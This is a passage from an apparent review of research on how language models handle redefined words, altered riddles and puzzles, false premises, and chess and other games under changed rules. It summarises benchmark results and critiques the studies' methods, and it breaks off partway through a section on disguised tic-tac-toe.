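The measure also tests for slightly more than the instruction requires. Someone who agrees to read "letter" as "mouse" can still write "mouse" when they mean the animal. The researchers acknowledge that a model that returns to "mouse" may therefore have changed its choice of words rather than misunderstood the definition.

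### Supplied and familiar meanings in translation

Translation avoids this problem because the output shows how the model understood the word. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) tests nine models on translating Mandarin sentences into English after the prompt has given a familiar noun a new meaning. For example, the prompt might say that 码农, "programmer", means "apple". A sentence about ripeness then favours the new meaning, while one about employment favours the familiar one. The study covers 150 nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments.

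The models used only the supplied meaning in 75% of translations and only the familiar one in 19%. The rest contained both or neither. The supplied meaning appeared in 86% of translations when it fitted the sentence better and 64% when the familiar meaning did. In a second experiment, both meanings came from the same category and fitted the sentence equally well. The models used the supplied one 80% of the time, so they were not just repairing sentences that would otherwise have made no sense.

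The way the prompt introduced the new meaning also made a difference. These are the percentages of translations that used the supplied meaning:

| Introduction | Meanings from different categories | Meanings from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore new word rules | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| Rule of a language game | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| Entry for a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5 | 82.0 |
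| Bare dictionary entry | 82.0 | 87.4 |
| Instruction to use it even against standard Mandarin | 84.5 | 87.9 |

The first row shows an error that most changed-rule tests can't detect, in which a model applies a new definition when it should use the familiar one. The prompt told the models to rely on their knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any new word rule, and then stated one. The correct response was the familiar translation, but seven of the nine models used the supplied meaning more than half the time.

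In all four families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger one used the supplied meaning more often. Redefine found the opposite in older models. More frequent use isn't always an improvement, because one prompt in five asked the models not to use the supplied meaning. Repeating the definition up to five times in one place didn't reliably increase its use. Models used it 87% of the time when one copy came before the task and another after the sentence, against 75% when the two copies were together.

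Wu and colleagues then reran the first experiment with reasoning switched on in three models. A model that followed every instruction would use the supplied meaning in four of the five kinds of prompt, or 80% of the time.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.4% | 99.6% |

GPT-5.5 ended up at almost exactly 80%. When told to ignore the new meaning, it used that meaning 29% of the time without reasoning and never with reasoning. In the other four kinds of prompt, it used the new meaning more than 99% of the time.

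The two Qwen models moved the other way. Their totals are so high that, even if they used the supplied meaning in every prompt that allowed it, they must also have used it in at least 93% and 97% of the prompts with instructions to ignore it. Reasoning made them apply definitions more consistently, whether or not they were supposed to. Without the "ignore" prompts, both would have seemed to follow rules almost perfectly. A changed-rule test should therefore include some items that state a rule and then make clear that it doesn't apply.

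The three models had different reasoning methods and length limits, so the study can't show why they diverged. It also used only one sentence pattern per category.

### When the definition is missing

Outside such tests, the definition is often somewhere the model can't see. One contract in the study by Wu and Xiao requires a distributor to report unauthorized use of the "Trademarks," which a separate clause defines as only the names listed in an exhibit. A reader who sees only the reporting clause would probably think the distributor must also report a similar, unlisted name. The model made this mistake without the definition and answered correctly with it.

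To compare kinds of word, Wu and Xiao wrote multiple-choice questions around invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then withheld the definitions. The models got these percentages wrong:

| Model (2026) | Common words with a new meaning | Invented words | Words with their usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2 | 25.3 | 14.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.5 | 12.7 | 4.2 |

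As with swapped operators and unfamiliar symbols, models made more errors when a definition conflicted with a familiar meaning than when it was simply new. This suggests that current models default to the usual meaning unless told otherwise. GPT-6 Astra almost always applied the redefinitions it was given, so its errors here come mostly from missing information.

The errors were also hard to spot. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For redefined common words, neither its stated confidence nor the agreement among its answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

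Supplying the source's definition raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to write its own definition first raised accuracy only to 71%, because it corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. The definition helped less in real contracts, where GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose from 79% to 84% and about half of its original errors remained. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, which may explain some of those errors.

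Language models drafted most of the questions and their answer keys. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, chosen mainly because checks had raised doubts about them, and found 14 invalid or poorly supported by the source. Removing those 14 barely changed how well the study could predict which questions were hard, but most of the other answer keys remain unreviewed.

### When the usual meaning is a sensible reading

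It is reasonable to assume the usual meaning when a passage gives no sign of another. Wu and Xiao explain the contract errors in terms of common ground, the knowledge that a writer expects readers to share. The clause about trademarks was written for people who had the definitions, which the model did not have.

A similar defence can apply when the definition is in the prompt, because a reader still has to judge how far it extends. Stringli and colleagues redefined π as −10 and asked for the Earth's surface area. The formula 4πr² then gives about −1.6 billion square kilometres. But redefining a symbol doesn't change the size of the planet, so one could fairly answer 510 million square kilometres, which the study counts as a failure. Some of the default answers to its hardest questions may be defensible for the same reason. If larger models are better at detecting absurd results, this could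 explain part of the trend with size, though the study didn't test that.

The later sentences in the mouse and letter study also give a reader reason to reconsider the redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky compare them with ordinary conversation. If someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left, the listener may conclude that the speaker no longer wants tea. Similarly, a writer who redefines "letter" as "mouse" and then writes "The mouse eats crumbs" evidently still uses "mouse" for the animal. They offer this as an analogy and don't claim that the model interprets speakers as people do.

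When the prompt said that a word "may mean" something instead of "means" it, the translation models' use of the supplied meaning fell from 75% to 57%. It fell by 25 percentage points where the sentence favoured the familiar meaning, but by only 11 where the sentence favoured the supplied one. This was a sensible response, since a careful human translator would probably also give more weight to the sentence when a dictionary definition was uncertain.

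But this defence can't excuse every default answer. Nobody who checked the Redefine sample thought that the first digit of π was still 3 after the prompt had redefined π as 462. The defence also doesn't explain why the translation models used the supplied meaning for 79% of rare words but only 71% of common ones, since the prompts stated the new meaning just as clearly for both. This gap, like the stronger interference Wang found for words with stronger associations, looks more like habit than a judgment about what the writer meant.

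Testers can reduce the ambiguity by stating how far a redefinition extends, for example by asking the model to use 462 in place of π in every calculation that follows. A human baseline would also help. If people apply the new meaning and a model doesn't, it is harder to explain the model's answer as a sensible interpretation of what the speaker meant.

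## Well-known problems with a changed condition or a false premise

Besides redefining a single word, researchers can alter a well-known problem, such as a riddle or a competition problem, so that its familiar solution no longer works. The original problem is then the default, and its solution is the default answer. Unlike a base-nine prompt, the altered problem often gives no sign that the change is deliberate, so a model may take the new condition for a mistake.

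### One phrase changed

Two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours. If they drive in opposite directions instead, they never meet. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built a test called RoR-Bench from pairs like this. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly from online brain teasers and children's puzzle collections. They then changed as few words as possible while making the solution completely different. The set has 158 text pairs and 57 pairs with images. These are the percentages correct for some of the text results:

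| Model (2024–2025) | Original | Changed | Changed, with a promise that the wording is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no long reasoning | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

Yan and colleagues report that the best models often lost more than 60 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 points, about three quarters of its original score.

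Thirty-two of the changed text problems have no solution, such as finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance. The models did especially badly on these, with o1 getting 14% right and DeepSeek-R1 3%. But leaving them out raises the two models' scores on the changed problems only to about 34% and 28%, so the unsolvable problems explain little of the drop in scores.

A more serious worry is that the models may have been trying to help by correcting an apparent mistake. Someone who asks how long two cars will take to meet presumably thinks they will meet, so "opposite directions" looks like a slip. The last column shows results with a prompt that guarantees the problem is correct and asks the model to follow its literal meaning. With this prompt, o1 gained another 11 points but DeepSeek-R1 gained fewer than 4, and the average loss across all the models shrank only from 52 points to 47. The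 prompt also made some models so literal that they refused to call a game fair without a definition of fairness, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

Scores fell by similar amounts on the image pairs, many of which show famous visual effects. GPT-4.5 dropped from 91.2% to 17.9% when the question or picture changed. Yan and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models with the largest drops were much more likely to identify the famous effect in their answers. Recognizing the effect helped models answer the original question but made them less accurate on the changed one.

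### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave altered riddles to people and newer models. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday.

The researchers removed the trick from 30 riddles in this way. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, answered every version ten times. One hundred adults answered six riddles each.

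| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The people's scores show that the altered riddles are fair, and easier than the real ones for someone who reads them as written. But all nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% over both kinds, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models supplied a trick the riddle didn't need.

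Fascendini and colleagues also checked which riddles the models had memorized by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Difficulty alone would not produce both effects, so this is good evidence that memory of the original caused many of the errors.

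None of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the study can't show whether a 2026 model using it would detect the change.

### Noticing a condition and then dropping it

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, argue that giving models time to think can make this problem worse. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. Of the mathematics problems, 34 come from the AIME, an American competition for high-school students, and 50 from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. GPT-4o-mini proposed 1,100 altered mathematics problems, and o4-mini and a human expert kept 84.

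The puzzles are variations on ten classic ones. In Fibonacci's puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month, and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence. In another puzzle, the task is to measure exactly 3 gallons with several jugs, one of which holds 3 gallons. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also makes small changes to familiar puzzles, and adds "mirror image" versions that steer the model towards the correct solution.

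A model that missed the word "permanently" has made a different error from one that read it and set it aside. Jang and colleagues build a kind of comprehension check into their score to separate the two. For each run k, let c_k be 1 if the answer is correct and p_k be 1 if the model noticed the condition, with 0 otherwise. The score is

Σ c_k p_k / Σ p_k

If a model notices the condition in 12 of 16 runs and answers correctly in 6 of those 12, its score is 50%. The other four runs don't affect the score.

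GPT-4o-mini judges whether a model noticed the condition by checking whether any part of the first 15 paragraphs of the model's reasoning resembles the reference solution. This test is imprecise, because a model could restate the condition accurately and still fail by starting on a different method.

A second measure, the "contamination ratio", tracks drift towards the familiar problem. The researchers convert each paragraph of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original problem's solution than to the altered problem's. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. When a reasoning model gave a wrong answer, the share tended to rise as the reasoning went on. That doesn't prove that the extra length caused the error, because a model that has already settled on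 the familiar problem will keep writing about it.

Jang and colleagues describe three ways the models failed to apply the condition. In "interpretation overload", the model shifts between several readings of a plain statement. In "input distrust", it treats part of the input as a typo or translation error, as one model did when told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

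### Whether the error margins support the claim

The study's main result is that reasoning models score lower than their non-reasoning counterparts. Each cell in the table gives two percentages on the score defined above, first for the non-reasoning model or mode and then for the reasoning one.

| Models (2024–2025) | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 59.1 ± 7.8 / 49.2 ± 6.8 | 56.0 ± 6.0 / 47.6 ± 5.9 | 40.9 ± 4.0 / 39.1 ± 4.4 |
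| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.7 ± 7.9 / 49.1 ± 8.2 | 60.7 ± 6.3 / 48.6 ± 6.4 | 66.2 ± 3.8 / 51.7 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, off / on | 45.1 ± 7.0 / 33.3 ± 6.6 | 50.5 ± 5.5 / 34.6 ± 5.6 | 74.3 ± 3.3 / 38.3 ± 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, off / on | 46.2 ± 7.4 / 24.1 ± 5.3 | 55.5 ± 5.7 / 27.5 ± 4.7 | 74.2 ± 3.4 / 38.5 ± 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off / on | 57.8 ± 7.9 / 57.0 ± 8.0 | 41.5 ± 5.8 / 40.4 ± 5.8 | 80.0 ± 3.9 / 65.9 ± 4.6 |
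| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off / on | 58.6 ± 7.2 / 50.5 ± 7.5 | 56.6 ± 5.6 / 56.4 ± 6.4 | 70.1 ± 4.2 / 69.4 ± 4.3 |

The first row compares a model with a version trained for reasoning, QwQ-32B, which scored about 10 points lower on AIME and 8 points lower on MATH500. The ranges overlap in both cases, but ranges can overlap even when a difference is real, so it is better to compare each difference with the combined margin. For AIME, the combined margin is √(7.8² + 6.8²) = 10.3 points, just larger than the difference. For MATH500, it is 8.5 points, also just larger.

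The paper doesn't define its margins, but they are about the size of one standard error for 34 or 50 questions. If that is what they are, chance would produce gaps this large about a third of the time. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more decisive. As published, the scores for this pair don't show that reasoning training made the model more rigid.

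The Qwen3 results are much stronger. Turning reasoning on lowered both models' puzzle scores by about 36 points, many times the margin. But each comparison is between two modes of the same model, so it shows an effect of reasoning at length rather than of the training.

The reasoning version scored lower in all 18 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. Part of the pattern may come from the score, which divides correct answers by the number of runs in which the model noticed the condition. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-32B noticed the condition in 73% of runs and answered 30% of all runs correctly. QwQ-32B noticed it in 98% and answered 38% correctly, so it solved more puzzles but got a lower score. The runs in which Qwen2.5-32B noticed the condition may also have involved easier puzzles. These effects can't explain the Qwen3 result, because Qwen3-32B's plain accuracy on the puzzles also fell,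 from 67.7% to 37.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 73.3% to 52.8%.

The mathematics problems have a further weakness. The paper prints six of them as samples, and three have faulty answers:

- One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- One assigns the digits 1 to 9 to nine letters, with a to f consecutive, and gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/ghi. But (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84.
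- One asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1, so there is no least value.

Six samples are too few to show how common such errors are. But the team marked the mathematics answers by exact match, so a model that correctly rejected −1 would lose the point, and a careful model could score lower than a careless one. The puzzles are therefore better evidence than the mathematics.

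### Rules and premises that contradict fact

Other tests state outright that something false is to count as true. For *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, in which two small reinforcement-trained models lost 34 and 28 points, the researchers took competition problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace the main rule in each with a false one. They give three examples of the failures:

| Stated rule | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
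|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract before multiplying and dividing | (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x is 0 | 3 | 1 |
| To count divisors, add one to each prime's exponent and sum the results | Number of divisors of 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Speed is time divided by distance | 120 km in 2 hours | 1/60 | 60 |

All three wrong answers are default answers. In the second example, the model correctly factored 12 into 2² × 3 but then multiplied 3 by 2, as the real rule requires, instead of adding them.

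Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so flawed questions can explain only a small part of the 34-point drop. The study doesn't report how the same models did on the altered problems before reinforcement training, so it doesn't show that the training caused the drop.

The logic study *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* allows a better comparison. It introduces CounterLogic, a test with 1,800 arguments in nine logical forms. Half of the arguments are valid, and half have conclusions that agree with common knowledge. For instance, "all cats are dogs, so some cats are dogs" is valid, but its conclusion is false. Models must judge only whether the conclusion follows, not whether the premises are true. The researchers ran 11 models on CounterLogic and five other test sets. On valid arguments, average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion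 was believable and 58% when it wasn't.

On CounterLogic, adding steps to the arguments didn't widen this gap, which suggests that difficulty with longer arguments wasn't the only cause. The gap was small for arguments of the form "if A then B; A; so B" but about 32 points for "A or B; not A; so B".

Two of the other sets separate the reasoning models from the rest. One consists of syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion, and the other, FOLIO, has longer stories. These are the percentages correct on valid arguments:

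| Model | Syllogisms, believable | Syllogisms, unbelievable | FOLIO, believable | FOLIO, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.5 | 49.3 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8 | 65.9 | 91.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 98.6 | 97.6 | 94.6 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 76.1 |

DeepSeek made the fourth model by training the third, Llama 3.3 70B, on the output of its reasoning model R1. The gap shrank from 30 points to 1 on syllogisms and from 27 to 15 on FOLIO. In this pair, reasoning training made the model's answers depend much less on whether a conclusion was believable, the opposite of what ReasoningTrap would suggest. The FOLIO gap is harder to interpret because the models themselves classified the conclusions as believable or unbelievable, and the unbelievable ones may also have been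 harder to derive.

The researchers also found that they could reduce the gap by first asking the model whether the conclusion was factually true and then asking, in a second message, whether it followed from the premises. This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy on syllogisms from 86.8% to 99.7%. Putting both questions in one message did not help.

### Instructions that contradict trained habits

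Companies train models to write clean prose, comment their code and give correct answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do the opposite when instructed, using 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in both languages. In English it scored 75.7%, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5 and 30.4% for the non-reasoning version of the smaller Qwen3-30B.

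Reasoning raised the English score of Qwen3-235B from 40.3% to 54.2%, whereas on ReasoningTrap it lowered the scores of a model with the same name and size. The results for each kind of instruction help to explain the difference:

| Instruction (English questions) | Qwen3-235B without reasoning | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Get a set number of easy questions wrong | 21.9% | 58.4% |
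| Avoid the usual formatting, such as lists | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Include deliberate flaws, such as typos | 35.7% | 56.6% |
| Give a counterfactual answer under stated constraints | 51.9% | 68.5% |
| Follow an instruction that changes partway through | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Write code without comments | 85.4% | 79.7% |
| Solve a simple problem that resembles a classic one | 46.8% | 40.3% |
| Notice that the question itself is faulty | 34.8% | 5.9% |

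In one question of the last kind, a factory's two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question asks how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points out that none of them is correct. The version with reasoning almost never did this, and Qwen3-30B also got worse with reasoning, falling from 27.0% to 11.1%. Both models also did worse with reasoning on the Chinese questions.

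There are only 45 faulty questions in each language. The result also doesn't hold for every model, since o3 scored 56.7% and GPT-5 scored 60.0% on the English questions. But in the Qwen3 models, reasoning helped most when the prompt spelled out the unusual request and hurt most when the model had to detect a problem the prompt didn't point out.

### When longer reasoning helps

The most direct test of length comes from Jang and colleagues, who cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer at once. These are its plain accuracy scores:

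| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No imposed limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

As the model reasoned for longer, its results steadily improved on the original AIME problems and worsened on the altered ones. The same happened on MATH500. With the shortest reasoning limit, the model did much better on the altered AIME problems than on the originals, so many of the alterations must have made the problems easier. Once the model has found a short solution, more reasoning can do little to improve it and can lead the model to doubt the altered condition.

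Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, by contrast, increased its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 26.5% to 38.5%. On altered AIME, it scored 19.1% at low effort, 25.0% at medium and 22.8% at high. The o4-mini scores in the study's main comparison match the low-effort ones, so they understate what the model could do.

These results suggest that longer reasoning helps when a model accepts the changed rule and has to apply it many times. That would also fit the results on programs with swapped operators, where the reasoning models did far better than the others. Longer reasoning is more likely to hurt when the changed condition makes a famous problem trivial, because the condition looks like a mistake and the familiar problem gives the model more to work on.

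If that is right, telling the model that the change is deliberate should help. Jang and colleagues tried three reminders that the problem had no typos and that the model should follow the instructions. The reminders raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording, and changed its accuracy on the original problems by no more than about 3 points. Even with the best reminder, the model scored below the 51.5% it reached with only 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

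RoR-Bench gives less encouraging evidence. Promising that the wording was correct raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the changed problems by 9 points without long reasoning but only 4 with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 6 points without long reasoning and 3 with it. The promise may be too general, since it doesn't identify the condition the model is likely to treat as a mistake. A better test would confirm that condition, for example by adding that the rabbits really can never breed, and vary how long the model reasons.

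## Chess and other games played under changed rules

A changed rule in a game is harder for a model to mistake for a misprint than a change in a riddle, and a program can check every move against the rules. Wu and colleagues included two games, chess and the card game SET, among their eleven tasks.

### Swapped chess pieces and an inverted card rule

In chess, a bishop slides diagonally, and a knight jumps two squares in one direction and one to the side. White's knights normally start on the squares b1 and g1, with the bishops beside them on c1 and f1. In the changed version, the knights and bishops of both players trade starting squares but still move as usual. The model's task is to determine whether the first four moves of a game, two by each player, are all legal.

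In a sample opening, each player first advances the pawn in front of the king. White then moves the piece on f1 one square diagonally, to e2. The move is legal in the standard setup, where that piece is a bishop, but illegal in the changed setup, where it is a knight, which can't move that way. The test has 400 openings, half legal only in the standard setup and half only in the changed one, so guessing would score 50%.

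SET cards differ in colour, shape, shading and number, and each attribute has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every attribute, they are all the same or all different. For the changed version, the researchers inverted the rule for number, so that two of the cards must share a number and the third must not. They showed the model 12 cards that contained exactly one valid set, told it two of the cards in that set, and asked it to name the third.

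Suppose one of those two cards shows two open green ovals and the other shows one solid green diamond. The third card must then show striped green squiggles, three of them under the usual rule and one or two under the inverted rule.

The table gives the percentages correct, first with the plain prompt and then with the step-by-step prompt.

| Model (2023) | Chess, standard | Chess, swapped | SET, usual rule | SET, inverted rule |
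|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 / 87.8 | 50.0 / 53.6 | 100 / 100 | 21 / 61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1 / 60.2 | 54.4 / 48.9 | 73 / 37 | 4 / 7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.2 / 60.2 | 50.0 / 50.4 | 55 / 64 | 21 / 35 |
| PaLM 2 | 48.0 / 48.5 | 51.5 / 51.2 | 55 / 62 | 17 / 13 |

In the comprehension check for chess, GPT-4 named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly every time, but it scored 53.6% on the openings, which is within the margin of error of guessing. The other three models scored not far above 50% even in the standard setup, so their chess scores could not fall much.

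GPT-4 could have got its score either by guessing or by judging the openings against the standard board. The prompts appear to use the same squares in both versions and rename the piece, so "bishop to e2" becomes "knight on the f-file to e2". A model that ignored the swap would correctly call this opening illegal, but only because the standard board has no knight on the f-file. It would wrongly reject most of the openings that only the new setup allows, such as one in which the knight jumps to g3, so its total would be close to 50%. Counting the "no" answers would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that used the standard board would answer "no" to nearly everything.

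The SET result is also hard to interpret, because the inverted rule adds a step. Under the usual rule, two cards determine the third, so a model can work out the answer without checking the board. The inverted rule always leaves two candidates, and the model has to check which one is on the board. A model that applied the inverted rule perfectly but skipped that check would score about 50%, so the extra step may account for some of GPT-4's 39-point gap.

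Misunderstanding the inverted rule also contributed to GPT-4's errors. With the plain prompt, it was 74% accurate at judging whether three given cards formed a set under that rule, compared with 50% for guessing. With the step-by-step prompt, its accuracy rose to 96%, and its score on the main task rose from 21% to 61%.

### A chess network without written rules

GPT-4 had to combine a description of the new setup with a list of moves. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied a model that gets no description. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on about 526 million positions from ordinary chess games. For each position, it learned to predict the move that Stockfish, a leading chess program, would choose. Nothing in the network's design prevents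 it from choosing an illegal move. Its training covered only one game, unlike that of networks other researchers have trained on several versions of the board game Othello.

The team then tried it on two chess variants. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and the goal is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing everything White has.

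Playing legally and playing well are separate abilities, and the variants affected them differently. For each game, the network played a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, except in Horde, where it faced five weakened versions of a related program that supports the variant. It also played people and other programs on the website Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves in the tournament | Place among six | Lichess players rated below it |
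|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.92% | 3rd | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 8.4% |

The network almost always moved legally, even in Horde, but its play against the programs got much weaker. Small differences in the legal-move rates also add up over a game. If errors were independent, a player making 40 moves at these rates would make at least one illegal move in about 3% of standard games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games.

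The Chess960 tournament was also an easier test than its name suggests, because Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides before the network took over. When Mészáros and colleagues had the network choose a first move directly from the shuffled starting positions, 96.45% of its choices were legal. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its choices were legal.

On Lichess, the network did nearly as well at Chess960 as at standard chess. The researchers suggest that its human opponents also lose some skill when the pieces are shuffled, because people depend on memorized openings, whereas Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games.

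In Horde, the network won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Black has a new goal, capturing all of White's pieces, because White has no king to checkmate. But capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so a network that does it out of habit can appear to have adapted to the new goal.

These results concern transfer, meaning whether skills learned in one game carry over to another. They don't show whether a model obeys a stated rule, because no rule was stated. The network also had an advantage over GPT-4 because it received the full position before every move, including the shuffled pieces, while GPT-4 had to work out the board from a sentence. The network's success suggests that GPT-4's trouble with the openings may have come partly from difficulty keeping track of an unfamiliar board, as well as from habit.

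### Complete rules written as code

General game playing is a branch of AI research in which a program receives the rules of a game only just before playing it. The rules are written in a formal language based on logic and specify the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and the result. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the rules of 35 games in this form, with no explanation in English. An exact simulator checked the models' answers.

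The set includes ordinary checkers, a version that forces players to capture whenever possible, and a version with new goals. The first figure in the table is the percentage of positions for which the model listed every legal move and no illegal ones. For the second, the model had to choose five legal moves in a row from the start and give the exact resulting position.

| Model | Ordinary | Forced capture | New goals |
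|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 80 / 85 | 100 / 70 | 75 / 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 30 / 40 | 40 / 15 | 20 / 45 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (2025) | 5 / 25 | 60 / 15 | 25 / 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

All the scores are multiples of five, which implies about 20 trials for each, so a 5-point difference is one answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three versions. Llama failed on all three, but this isn't evidence about defaults, because Llama can't list the moves of the ordinary game and so has no default skill to fall back on.

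The new-goals column doesn't show whether a model follows the new goals, because neither task requires a model to say who has won. A model could ignore the new goals completely and lose no points. The same is true of the "suicide" versions of Connect Four, Othello and other games in the set, which reverse the usual aim.

Forced capture changes which moves are legal, but no model did worse on the listing task with it than without it. This is evidence against the claim that models always fall back on the familiar rules. A model that ignored forced capture would have listed extra, illegal moves whenever a capture was available, and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed none.

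But the comparison is imperfect. Forced capture shortens the list of legal moves whenever a capture is possible, which makes the full list easier to produce. The two rulebooks also differ in more than one rule. The ordinary version uses 272 fixed facts to work out the next position, while the forced-capture version uses 131. It is also unclear which version is the default, since the official rules of American and British checkers require captures. A model that expected forced captures would have an advantage in the "changed" game.

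When the models had to choose the moves themselves, the three that scored above zero all did worse with forced capture. Missing a single capture makes the whole sequence illegal. A model may therefore apply the rule when listing legal moves but not when playing. Each score fell by only two to five answers, so this is weak evidence at most.

A trading game called *farmers* gives clearer evidence that models tend to follow their expectations. Its human author left out two rules, so a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they already hold. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the rulebook contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. When the Gemini models simulated the game, they behaved as if the missing rules were there. A person might welcome that correction in conversation, but here it produced the wrong game position. So even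 a model that can follow a complete rulebook may replace a rule that seems unreasonable.

In another test, the researchers kept the rules and changed only the names. They replaced words such as "cell" and "opponent" throughout the rulebooks and asked for the position after five given moves. These are the percentages of exactly correct positions, averaged over the 35 games:

| Names in the rulebook | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
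|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 59 | 39 |
| Random strings | 64 | 41 | 8 |
| Numbered terms ("term12") | 58 | 43 | 8 |
| Unrelated words ("openvessel") | 52 | 31 | 1 |

Unrelated words did significantly more harm than random strings in all three models. Świechowski and colleagues think the words' real meanings interfered with the rules. That would fit the results from the programs with swapped operators, where misleading symbols usually did more harm than meaningless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from the original names to random strings was not statistically significant, which suggests that it relied mainly on the logic of the rules.

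### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Renaming changes a game's appearance and leaves its rules alone. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, took this further by disguising tic-tac-toe so thoroughly that the board disappears. In one disguise, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. To see why this is tic-tac-toe, write the numbers in a square:

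| | | |
|---|---|---|
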